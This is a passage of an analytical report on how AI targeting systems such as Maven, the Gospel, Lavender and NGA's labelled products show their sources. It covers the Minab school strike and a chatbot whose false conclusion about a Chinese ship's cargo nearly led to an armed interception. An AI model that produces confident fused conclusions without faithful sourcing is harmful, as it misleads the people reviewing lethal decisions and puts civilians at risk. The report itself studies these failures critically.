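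A system can skip a level of source information. For example, it could show a reviewer a judgement of how reliable a human-source report was, even if the reviewer isn't cleared to read the report itself. Directive 206's citations cover the list of sources and the links to them, and its descriptors and summaries cover the judgement of their quality.

### How a detection becomes a nomination in Maven

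The name "Maven" refers to two related things. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users see a map, choose targets and request strikes. NGA Maven supplies image-recognition models, and the platform displays what they detect.

Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. CSIS cites that figure and adds that people in the industry say it has since grown significantly. The inputs include drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* also lists intelligence reports. Each source is presumably a feed or database rather than a single report, so the number does not indicate how much evidence there is for any one target.

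In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a computer-vision model finds an object in satellite or drone imagery and puts a yellow box around it. When a user selects the object, the software suggests aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them based on time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. The Pentagon's AI chief later said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

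More people take part than the demonstrations suggest. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET study, draws on interviews with members of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Analysts review the images that the software highlights, and decision-makers choose targets from them. A request for approval then goes up the chain of command before a unit fires. In practice, a yellow box becomes a nomination when somebody selects it and sends it on. It is unclear where in this sequence the intelligence agencies would vote on a target or a lawyer would give advice. Either step might happen elsewhere in the software or outside it.

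A correct detection can reveal very little about whether the object is a lawful target. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, though the detection could not show who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, takes its account of the software's role from Manson's book. Two of the men in the vehicle died and the third lost an arm. The survivor told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

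Language models can add a step between a reviewer and the evidence. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can search large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of image detections and find patterns over time. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, detections from an outside AI system entered Maven, and users could ask a language model about them. Anyone relying on its answer would be two models away from the original image. It is unclear whether these answers and summaries cite the records they draw on.

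### Can a Maven user open the sources?

Users can probably open some of the underlying sources. CSIS describes a single map on which users can switch between sensor types without leaving the platform. Analysts previously had to consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes paper printouts from terminals in different places. Users can also confirm or correct the labels that AI models give to objects, so they can presumably see the images.

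Quick access to imagery could leave more time for checking targets. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Even if those numbers are rough, a reviewer who can open the imagery in seconds can question a target more easily than one who has to request it from another office.

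But someone who can reach the feeds may not be able to see which records support a nomination. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether a user who clicked on Building 14 would find the five-month-old human-source report attached to it, or would have to know that the report existed and search for it.

According to Probasco, Maven can also restrict data and change the display based on a user's role or clearance, which helps American forces share the platform with allies. Two reviewers of the same nomination might therefore see different evidence, and the one with less access might not know that anything was missing. Palantir lists "machine-assisted disclosure" among Maven's basic capabilities, but the term refers to managing the release of intelligence to foreign partners, not to explaining a target's sources to its reviewer.

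The CSIS account does not mention confidence scores or the age of the records behind a target. The figures it does mention, such as distance and fuel, help a user choose a weapon. These omissions are only weak evidence that Maven lacks such information, because officials have good reason to keep classified reports out of a public demonstration, and Probasco deliberately left out details of a system in operational use. Maven probably stores some dates, but it is less clear whether a reviewer sees them in time. This matters because records can be badly out of date, as the record for the Minab school site was, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

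Some users have learned the software's weaknesses by working with it. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm performing less well as the weather changed, and the developers then improved it. Such knowledge is useful for judging quality, but a lawyer looking at a single target would not have it unless somebody mentioned it or put it on the screen.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from officials, Palantir or people who helped to build Maven. CSIS also used unpublished Palantir documents, which outsiders cannot check. These sources are good evidence of what features exist, though the vendor and its customer both have an interest in making those features look good. They provide little reliable evidence of how reviewers behave, and none of the named people CSIS quotes describes vetting a particular nomination. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without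 sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it offers measurements only of speed and staffing.

### Targets, users and staff

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency is that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Probasco published it in 2024, and CSIS quotes that version. In May 2025, Whitworth, as NGA's director, repeated it in very similar words and said that the team had even exceeded the earlier cell's performance (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). The three accounts are probably not independent, and the comparison is between an exercise and a war. It also concerns efficiency, so it does not show whether the smaller team made fewer mistakes.

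Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. At that rate, a 20-person cell would have 72 seconds of staff time for each decision. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds. The Army may not have meant one cell of that size, but the calculation shows roughly how much a reviewer could read. In that time, a reviewer could read a list of five dated records but not the full text of five reports.

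In the first month of the Iran war, US and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets, according to O'Connor, or more than 400 a day on average. It is not clear how many came from Maven. Shabibi reports that the number of strikes Maven's algorithms assisted in the earlier campaigns in Iraq and Syria is still classified. Manson reports one unnamed NGA official's estimate that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. None of these figures counts the nominations that reviewers rejected or sent back with questions, which would be a much better indication of how carefully people looked.

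The number of users is also uncertain. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 in May 2025, and it estimates roughly 80,000 now by applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Whitworth, also in May 2025, gave 20,000 as the number of active users of NGA Maven, who reached it through more than 35 different tools. If both figures come from the same count, it may include people who never used the Maven Smart System, and the estimate of 80,000 would be too high. The evidence that access has widened is better. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps made the platform available to all its commands in October 2026.

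### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has used two tools in Gaza that combine intelligence for its analysts. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use, and Lavender organises information about people. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Barcelona research institute, classes the military's AI targeting tools as decision-support systems, which assist analysts and commanders but do not carry out attacks themselves.

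In April 2024, +972 Magazine published the testimony of Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender. They said the list of targets was so long, and most people on it were of such low importance, that they spent only seconds on each one, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. According to +972, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind Lavender's choices. Fortune (2024) relayed the officers' account but noted that they were all anonymous and that it could not verify what they said.

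Israel's military rejected such reports in a statement dated 18 June 2024. The statement was last revised in October 2026, so some of the wording may be newer than the dispute. According to the IDF (2024), an analyst who receives a suggestion from the Gospel must independently examine its basis "in light of the sources the suggestion is based on". An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. The military describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It says neither tool produces intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise reach.

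The two accounts do not disagree about everything:

| Question | Officers quoted by +972 | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| Could analysts reach the raw intelligence? | They complained about a lack of checking, not a lack of access | Yes |
| Did they have to examine it? | No, in the case of Lavender | Yes, in the case of the Gospel. For Lavender, an entry cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target |
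| How much checking did they do? | Seconds, mostly to confirm that the target was a man | It gives no review times |

The military's clearest instruction to examine sources therefore concerns objects, while the officers were talking about people. Its rule for Lavender is looser, requiring that the database not be the "sole" basis. An officer who confirmed that a listed person was a man would technically have met that rule by adding a second fact, though a person's sex is almost useless for telling a fighter from a civilian. The military could fairly reply that it also requires a trained analyst to show that each person targeted meets the legal definition of a target, which checking someone's sex could not do. If the officers' account is accurate, either they broke the rules or commanders applied them very loosely.

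An official statement is better evidence of the rules than the officers' accounts are, but the officers are better placed to describe what happened in practice. The military has not supported its account with figures for how long reviews took or how many suggestions analysts rejected. Because the officers are anonymous, it is hard to judge how typical their experience was.

Later reports have not resolved what source information the systems show. An Israeli intelligence official told the Washington Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the military's "big data processing" systems, according to a version of the article in the NZ Herald. A signature shows who accepted a recommendation, but not what that person read first. The same investigation, as reprinted by The Jerusalem Post, lists intercepted communications and satellite footage among the Gospel's inputs. The military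 told the Washington Post that its tools had made the process more accurate.

Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but the military says it regularly updates Lavender and verifies its data. If Human Rights Watch is right, links to the sources would help only analysts who had time to notice the faults in them. IEMed also criticises a lack of assessments after operations. Without these assessments, the military would struggle to work out how often a tool's suggestions were wrong, so it could not give its analysts a reliable error rate.

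### NGA's label for machine-generated products

NGA has given the most detailed public description of a label. In June 2025, its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference that the agency puts a standard template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around AI-generated products. He wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at so they could ask further questions. He suggested that NGA was the first US intelligence agency to do this routinely.

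Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the template includes a matrix showing whether software interpreted the image, distributed the product, or both. The matrix provides a small part of a provenance record because it identifies some of the processing steps. Whitworth described the products as entirely machine-generated, but the matrix leaves open the possibility that an analyst interpreted the image and software only distributed the product.

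NGA declined to release the template or its full wording. Whitworth and the agency's spokesperson described nothing that would show a reader which images the software used, how old they were or how clearly they showed the object, though the template may contain some of this. The spokesperson said that software generates each label from information included with the product, so NGA could presumably add an image's date easily if it does not already.

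The label may also fail to reach the person reviewing a target. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that NGA Maven shares its detections with partners to use in their own tools. Whitworth described a label on finished products, and it is unclear whether a single detection keeps its label when it appears on a command's map. Directive 505 does not require a command to pass on an AI notice, so the reviewer might see only a yellow box even if NGA labeled its product properly.

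The agency has a separate pilot programme for judging the quality of models. NGA evaluates how developers built and tested a model, and Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models* quotes Whitworth on the "methodology and robustness" of that work. By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, including one that NGA Maven uses. It had also set criteria for a "model card", a short document describing a model. Accreditation could reassure the reviewer of Building 14 that a detector generally works well, but the reviewer still could not learn from it whether cloud had covered half the building on the day of the picture.

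Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, has said less about labelling. Her written evidence to Congress, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* (2026), does not mention the label. In it, she explains that analysts use Maven's computer vision to sort, interpret and distribute intelligence, and that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. According to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), she announced in May 2026 that NGA was finishing a framework for becoming an "AI first" organisation, which would cover AI governance and keep people involved in the most important decisions. The framework might extend the label to sources or replace it.

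### Where each system falls on the scale

The table below grades what the public evidence supports for a single target or product. "Unknown" does not mean a system lacks the feature.

| System | Label that AI was used | List of inputs | Links to inputs | Judgement of their quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Yes for image detections, in official demonstrations. Unknown for nominations that combine several inputs | Unknown | Likely for imagery, from official and vendor accounts. Unknown for the reports behind a nomination | Unknown |
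| The Gospel | The analyst knows that the suggestion came from the tool. Unknown for later reviewers | Implied by the military's rule that analysts examine the sources | Analysts have access, according to the military. Unknown whether the tool itself provides links | Unknown. The military says analysts assessed the sources beforehand |
| Lavender | The analyst knows that the entry came from the database. Unknown for later reviewers | Unknown | Analysts have access, according to the military. Anonymous officers describe little use of it | Unknown. The military says it verifies the data, and Human Rights Watch disputes their quality |
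| NGA's machine-generated products | Yes, with the step that software performed, according to the agency's director | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for sources. NGA accredits some models |

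## What went wrong with source information in two cases of 2026?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, missiles hit a school in the town of Minab. A US military database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. That spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. In both cases, analysts could have cited their sources correctly without exposing the mistake, because the database entry on Minab was itself wrong, and the conclusion about the ship's cargo was false even if the sources were accurate.

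### The school and its database entry

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156, in O'Connor, to 175, in Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg article.

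The evidence is better for the deaths than for their cause. The monitoring group Airwars recorded the victims' names and ages, and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) explains that the Associated Press drew on that work to reconstruct the strike. Accounts of how the school became a target come largely from unnamed officials.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Years before the attack, satellite images showed walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some intelligence analysts noticed these changes, but nobody added them to the main targeting database, according to Chennamkulath's summary of a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026.

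One of the warnings dates from 2019, when an analyst recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The target database, called the Modernized Integrated Database, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Defense HUMINT made a similar mistake in 2002, when it declared one of the Iraqi sources a fabricator but did not attach the warning to that source's report.

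The news reports about Minab are less independent than they look. The Decoder credits the story of the 2019 note to the Los Angeles Times, but adds that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the database, gave its response to Bloomberg. The newspaper therefore probably reprinted a Bloomberg article. Bloomberg had also reported in June that poor coordination between agencies led to the strike. The newspaper story, the June article and the September investigation may therefore all come from Bloomberg, in which case they are not three independent confirmations.

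The claim that the targeting data were outdated has broader support. Reuters (2026) reported it in March, citing two people familiar with the matter, although different news organisations can rely on the same anonymous officials.

### What Maven contributed

Bloomberg's sources for the September investigation had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System included the school site among the targets it recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much. The software had cut the time needed to prepare a target list from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

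Other accounts put more of the blame on people. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it was probably an ordinary human mistake. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* (heise online) reports an intermediate view, that the cause was a combination of neglected data and a fast, software-supported process that left too little opportunity for human review.

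Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. DIA did not directly address the database's flaws and referred generally to its analysts' thorough work.

These positions can all be true. The label was wrong before Maven processed it, and Maven could have passed it on as designed. But a false label can seem better supported once it appears in a list of recommendations. A reviewer who saw the database entry and then Maven's recommendation might have treated them as two reasons to strike, even though the recommendation came from the entry. It is unclear whether any reviewer reasoned this way, but it would help explain the overconfidence Bloomberg's sources described.

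The United States might have hit the school without Maven. Outdated databases also failed to prevent the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

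The Pentagon could clear up much of this. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN reporting in The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg learned that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November to release them. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November. The military has not formally accepted responsibility, though Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

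### Testing the Minab entry against Directive 206

Under the Joint Chiefs' 2016 standards, the target folder on the Minab site should have followed Directive 206, but it is unclear what the folder contained or whether staff compiled a full one. The table shows what they might have written in good faith.

| Device | What staff might have written | Would it have exposed the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | The database entry's identifier, producer and date | No. The entry existed and did classify the site as military |
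| Source descriptor | The age of the observations behind the entry | Possibly, if staff gave the date when someone last saw military activity there |
| Source summary statement | "The military label depends on one database entry. We found no conflicting reports." | Partly. A reader would learn how thin the evidence was, but not that the 2019 note existed |

The citation is the easiest of the three to get right, but it is the least useful here because a reviewer who followed it would have found an official record that agreed with the nomination. The directive's rule on original sources might have led staff from that entry to the observations it was based on, but only if the database had kept a link to them.

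A date would have helped only if it was the right one. Staff had reviewed the building several times, so a "last reviewed" date could have been fairly recent. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, or from about 2019. According to the satellite analysis Livingstone cited, the wall separating the school from the base had appeared by 2016. If both reports are correct, even the old imagery showed the wall.

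The age of the pictures is therefore only part of the explanation. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* suggests that reviewers also had little reason to doubt that the area was military, because they had outdated information and did not compare newer images with older ones. A walled building beside a naval base does not look out of place to someone who has just read that it belongs to the IRGC. The most useful date would have been that of the last observation supporting the military label, probably made before the wall went up.

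The directive sets no threshold for when a source's age matters, so staff could have omitted that date and still argued that they had followed it. Central Command's own age limit for target intelligence is not public, so it is unclear whether the site should have come off its list.

The 2019 note would have been the best evidence against the label, but the author of a summary can report a conflict only if they know about it. Writing "We found no conflicting reports" would have been honest but badly misleading. A reviewer would have known where else to look if the author had written "We searched only the main target database", but Directive 206 does not call for analysts to list the databases they searched.

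Vetting by the intelligence agencies might have uncovered the note. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used the optional vetting process. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. But vetting would have helped only if an agency had searched the tool that held the note. If the agencies had checked the same entry and concurred, the commander would have received several votes based on the same mistake.

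### The changes to Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence underlying a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence on civilian activity around potential targets and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

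These changes fairly directly address what went wrong at Minab. Semafor notes that a fair amount of public information showed a school on the base. Software that compared the database label with an ordinary online map could have found the contradiction and sent the site back to an analyst. An adversary could exploit such a check by listing a barracks online as a school, so a warning should prompt people to review the site, not automatically remove it from the target list.

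Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school that the main database lists as a barracks, the false entry remains until the office responsible for it changes it. Anyone who consults the database through another program before then may see the old label with no warning.

This limit makes sense because a program that could rewrite the main record might introduce its own mistakes, and everyone who relied on the record would inherit them. Developers could still attach an unresolved warning to the entry, so that the warning appears wherever the entry does. It is unclear whether they have done this, whether Maven now searches the tool that held the 2019 note, or whether the lawyer and commander, as well as the analyst, see Maven's warnings.

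### The report on the Chinese ship

The second case came to light on 18 September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

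An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

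The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called it off. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One of its sources described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

Ynet's account of CNN's report shows how a summary can lose detail about sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces an extract from CNN in which four people confirmed the plan to intercept the ship, but only two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. Ynet attributed both details to all four. All of this coverage traces back to one CNN article, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the cargo information originated,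 responded to CNN's questions.

In the ship report, a machine had fused several kinds of intelligence into one conclusion, and people prepared an armed operation because of it. The report was not strictly a target nomination, because it did not propose an attack.

### How a false report could have had correct sources

Special Operations Command is a combatant command, so Directive 206 did not bind the analyst by its own terms. The documents were genuine, so even if the analyst had followed the directive, the endnotes could have accurately identified the manifest and the intercepts, the descriptors could have correctly explained where each came from, and the conclusion would still have been false.

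Citations would still have helped more here than at Minab, because a reader could have checked the conclusion against the documents, which seems to be roughly how officials found the mistake. How much information a reader would have needed depends on what the chatbot got wrong. If it misread an item on the manifest, opening the manifest might have been enough. If it connected the manifest to an intercept about a different ship, each document could have looked fine on its own, and the reader would have needed to know why the chatbot had linked them. If it invented the claim, a search for supporting text would have found nothing.

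A summary of the sources might have made matters worse. The chatbot could have written that the manifest and the signals intelligence supported each other, which would have reassured a busy reader. Directive 203 is more relevant here because it expects analysts to describe their methods as well as their sources. One sentence would have been enough: "A chatbot identified this cargo, and nobody has checked its answer against the manifest." But an analyst who trusted the chatbot might not have thought the sentence worth writing.

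The standard format probably made readers less suspicious, because decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. Schuler (2026) observes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar layout apparently made the flawed analysis look conventional. Producing a standard layout used to take effort, so the layout was weak evidence that a trained person had worked through the material. A language model can now produce one in seconds, whatever the quality of the analysis.

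A label like NGA's "machine-generated" template might have prompted an earlier check, since officials learned of the chatbot only when they examined the report. Such a label would be less effective as a warning, though, if most reports carried one. The warning rule in the 2024 framework was probably still in force that spring, but it covered only analysis based solely on AI, and here a person had chosen the inputs. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information.

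### Would better sourcing have changed the decisions?

Neither case can prove that reviewers would have caught more errors with fuller sources, because there is no matching group of nominations with fuller sources for comparison. Both cases became public because something went badly wrong, so they do not indicate how often machine-fused products are mistaken or how often reviewers quietly correct them.

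The ship case is more encouraging, because people looked at the evidence and stopped in time. But it is unclear what made them look, and a standing procedure would probably be more reliable than one official's hunch at catching similar errors again. Officials were also considering a single operation against a Chinese vessel, with an obvious risk of escalation. At Minab the school was one of more than 1,000 targets in a day, and few of those targets can have received as much attention as the ship.

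Even a reviewer who had seen the right dates and the 2019 note might have approved the Minab target. CIA analysts explained away the wall that contradicted Curveball's story, and staff who trusted Maven's recommendations could have explained away a playground on a naval base just as easily, perhaps as a facility for officers' families. The Pentagon's findings might show whether the evidence of a school ever reached the people who approved the strike.

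## Can a fused nomination be traced back to its sources?

Software that follows written rules can keep an exact record of which sources led to a target nomination and how the rules combined them. With a learned model, engineers can record every input but can only estimate how much each one mattered. A language model can cite sources for its conclusions, but in tests published in 2026 many of those citations did not support the text. For all three kinds of software, somebody has to label each record with its origin before the program merges it with others.

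### What a provenance record contains

A common format for provenance records has existed for more than a decade. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes the history of a thing using entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, an activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, and an agent bears some responsibility for what happened. For Building 14, the supposed rocket workshop, the record might contain the following:

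| Type | For Building 14 |
|---|---|
| Entities | The satellite picture, the five records and the "rocket workshop" label |
| Activities | The detector's run on the picture, and the fusion program's run on the five records |
| Agents | The two programs, the engineers who maintain them and the command that operates them |

Links between these items show that the fusion run "used" the five records and "generated" the label. The provenance record can also identify the plan the program followed, such as a particular version of its rules.

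A process can use something without its result deriving from it. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a log showing that the fusion program read the six-year-old database entry does not prove that the entry affected the label. W3C leaves others to determine when one thing derives from another.

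A nomination is also harder to trace when its source records change. W3C treats a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities because different things are true of each. Versions of a database entry need to be distinguished in the same way. If the provenance record points only to "the entry for Building 14" and someone corrects that entry after a strike, an investigator who follows the link will find the corrected version instead of the one the software read.

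### Which records were enough?

Database researchers have developed more exact ways to describe how a result depends on its inputs. Suppose that the fusion program nominates a building whenever at least one of these rules applies:

- an image detection and phone data both suggest a workshop
- a human-source report and a database entry both describe one
- a human-source report and a social media post both describe one

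Building 14 satisfies all of them. As before, the letters stand for image (i), phones (p), human source (h), database (d) and social media (s). The definitions come from *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009).

| Kind of provenance | Question | Answer for Building 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Which records contributed? | i, p, h, d, s |
| Why-provenance | Which groups of records were each enough? | {i, p}, {h, d}, {h, s} |
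| How-provenance | How did the rules combine them? | ip + hd + hs |
| Where-provenance | Where did the program copy a value from? | For example, the words "rocket workshop" from entry d |

Where-provenance could show a reviewer that the program copied the words "rocket workshop" from the old database entry, in which case the recent image may have contributed only the fact that a building was there. ProvSQL's *Where-Provenance* describes a working tool that records the table, row and column behind each value in a database result. But where-provenance depends on how a programmer wrote the query. If two tables both contain a building's name, two queries with identical results may copy it from different tables.

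Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen introduced how-provenance in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). They noticed that databases handling duplicates, uncertain records and probabilities all used much the same arithmetic, and proposed storing that arithmetic as a formula. The formula multiplies records that a rule needed together and adds alternative routes to the same result. It follows the ordinary rules of school algebra, but without subtraction. A system with this kind of addition and multiplication is called a commutative semiring.

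A list of inputs may not show which of them a result needs. In an example from Green and colleagues, two results have the same inputs, r and s, but the formula for one is 2r² + rs and for the other is 2s² + rs. If someone withdraws r, the first result disappears because every route to it uses r, while the second remains because the program can produce it from s alone.

Once a system has stored a formula, people can put different values into it without rerunning the original program. To test which records a nomination needs, they can replace each valid record with 1 and each withdrawn one with 0. If the agency withdraws the human-source report, ip + hd + hs becomes ip, so the image and phone data are still enough to support the nomination. If it also withdraws the image, the formula becomes 0 and the nomination should disappear. This calculation could be used in the kind of recall system that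 the WMD Commission wanted after Iraq.

### Building 14 in full

Now suppose an analyst discovers that the social media post merely repeats what the human source said. The two records have one origin, so the analyst replaces s with h and simplifies:

| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | ip + hd + hs | Three pairs of records each satisfy a rule |
| Replace s with h | ip + hd + h² | The post repeats the human source |
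| Replace h² with h | ip + hd + h | Using one source twice needs nothing beyond that source |
| Replace h + hd with h | ip + h | If h is enough by itself, adding d makes no difference |

The last step is called absorption. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) describes these simplifications, which include removing exponents and repeated identical routes. The result lists the smallest groups of records that are enough to produce the nomination, which Cheney and colleagues call the "minimal witness basis". A practical advantage is that this list stays the same when engineers rewrite the rules in an equivalent form.

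The human report alone is therefore enough to sustain the nomination. Every rule required two records, but the program accepted two records of one person's claim, so a safeguard against relying on one source failed.

Simplification also discards information. A reviewer can see from ip + h that the human report is sufficient, but not why. The term h² in the earlier formula shows that one source filled both places in a two-source rule, so a system should keep the full formula even if it displays only the short one.

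The analyst also has to decide how to treat the copy. Replacing s with h describes what the program did, while replacing it with 0 describes what the program would have done if it had ignored the post, and leaves ip + hd. The human report would then need support from the database entry. If that entry came from the same person, the analyst should remove it too, leaving only ip. A rule requiring independent sources would have produced this result from the start.

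The formula shows what the nomination depends on, but not how probable it is. For that, suppose the odds that Building 14 is a workshop start out even and the human report has a likelihood ratio of 3, like the reports in the earlier truck example:

- with the report alone, the odds are 3 to 1, so the probability is 3/4 = 0.75
- with the post counted as independent evidence of the same strength, the odds are 9 to 1, so the probability is 9/10 = 0.90

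If the command accepted nominations only above 0.85, the copied post would be enough to carry Building 14 over the limit.

### Where the formulas become harder to use

The method works best for rules built from "and" and "or". It is harder to apply to rules that depend on missing evidence, such as one that nominates a building unless it appears on a list of protected sites. *Data Flow Control* (2026), which applies provenance formulas to AI agents, notes that researchers have no universally accepted formula for this kind of subtraction. They also lack one for some calculations that repeat or use a moving window of time, such as a rule about phones seen during the past week.

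This gap matters in cases like Minab, where the main database did not record a school. A system can still log which lists the program searched, which versions it used, and that it found no match.

The basic formula also does not capture how a program calculates counts and totals, such as when a rule requires at least 20 phones near a building. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) describes an extension that adds an operator for this purpose. Its method changes the queries sent to a database rather than the database software, which could make it easier to add provenance to an older system.

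A statistical fusion program that multiplies likelihood ratios can store the ratio it assigned to each record, so an engineer can remove any record and calculate the new probability exactly. A reviewer would learn more from these ratios than from a list of sufficient groups. Suppose the odds start even, five independent records each double them, and the program nominates anything above a probability of 0.85. Two records give 0.80 and three give 0.89, so any three are enough, and the list would contain ten different groups of three.

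An exact calculation can still include a bad estimate. Someone chose the ratio of three for the human report, and the provenance record can be used to identify that decision but not to show that it was right.

### What a learned model leaves out

Developers can log every record they give to a learned model, along with the model's version and settings, but they have no rule showing which of those records the output needed. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois Chicago explain that without any information about the rule, an investigator has to test every possible subset of the inputs, which means 2ⁿ subsets for n inputs.

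Building 14 has five records, so a computer could quickly test all 32 subsets. Thirty records would have more than a billion subsets. The count of five also understates the number of inputs, because a model produced one of the records by analysing thousands of pixels.

Even a complete test would need careful interpretation. If developers trained the model only on cases with both imagery and phone data, removing the phone data gives it a kind of input it has never processed. The score might then change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the phone data was important. Engineers can estimate each input's influence with feature-attribution scores, but these do not provide a formula like ip + h.

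The log would also leave out the model's training examples. A detector may label a roof as a workshop because it resembles buildings in its training data, and none of those buildings appears among the five records. Developers can identify the training dataset exactly, but working out which examples led to a particular label is much harder.

If engineers keep the other inputs, the model and the settings the same, they can at least rerun the case without the human report and see whether the label changes. A reviewer worried about one doubtful source may find this more useful than a general explanation of how the model works.

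### Are a language model's citations accurate?

A language model might write "Building 14 is a rocket workshop" and cite the human-source report. The citation is accurate if the report supports the claim, and faithful if the model also relied on the report to produce the claim.

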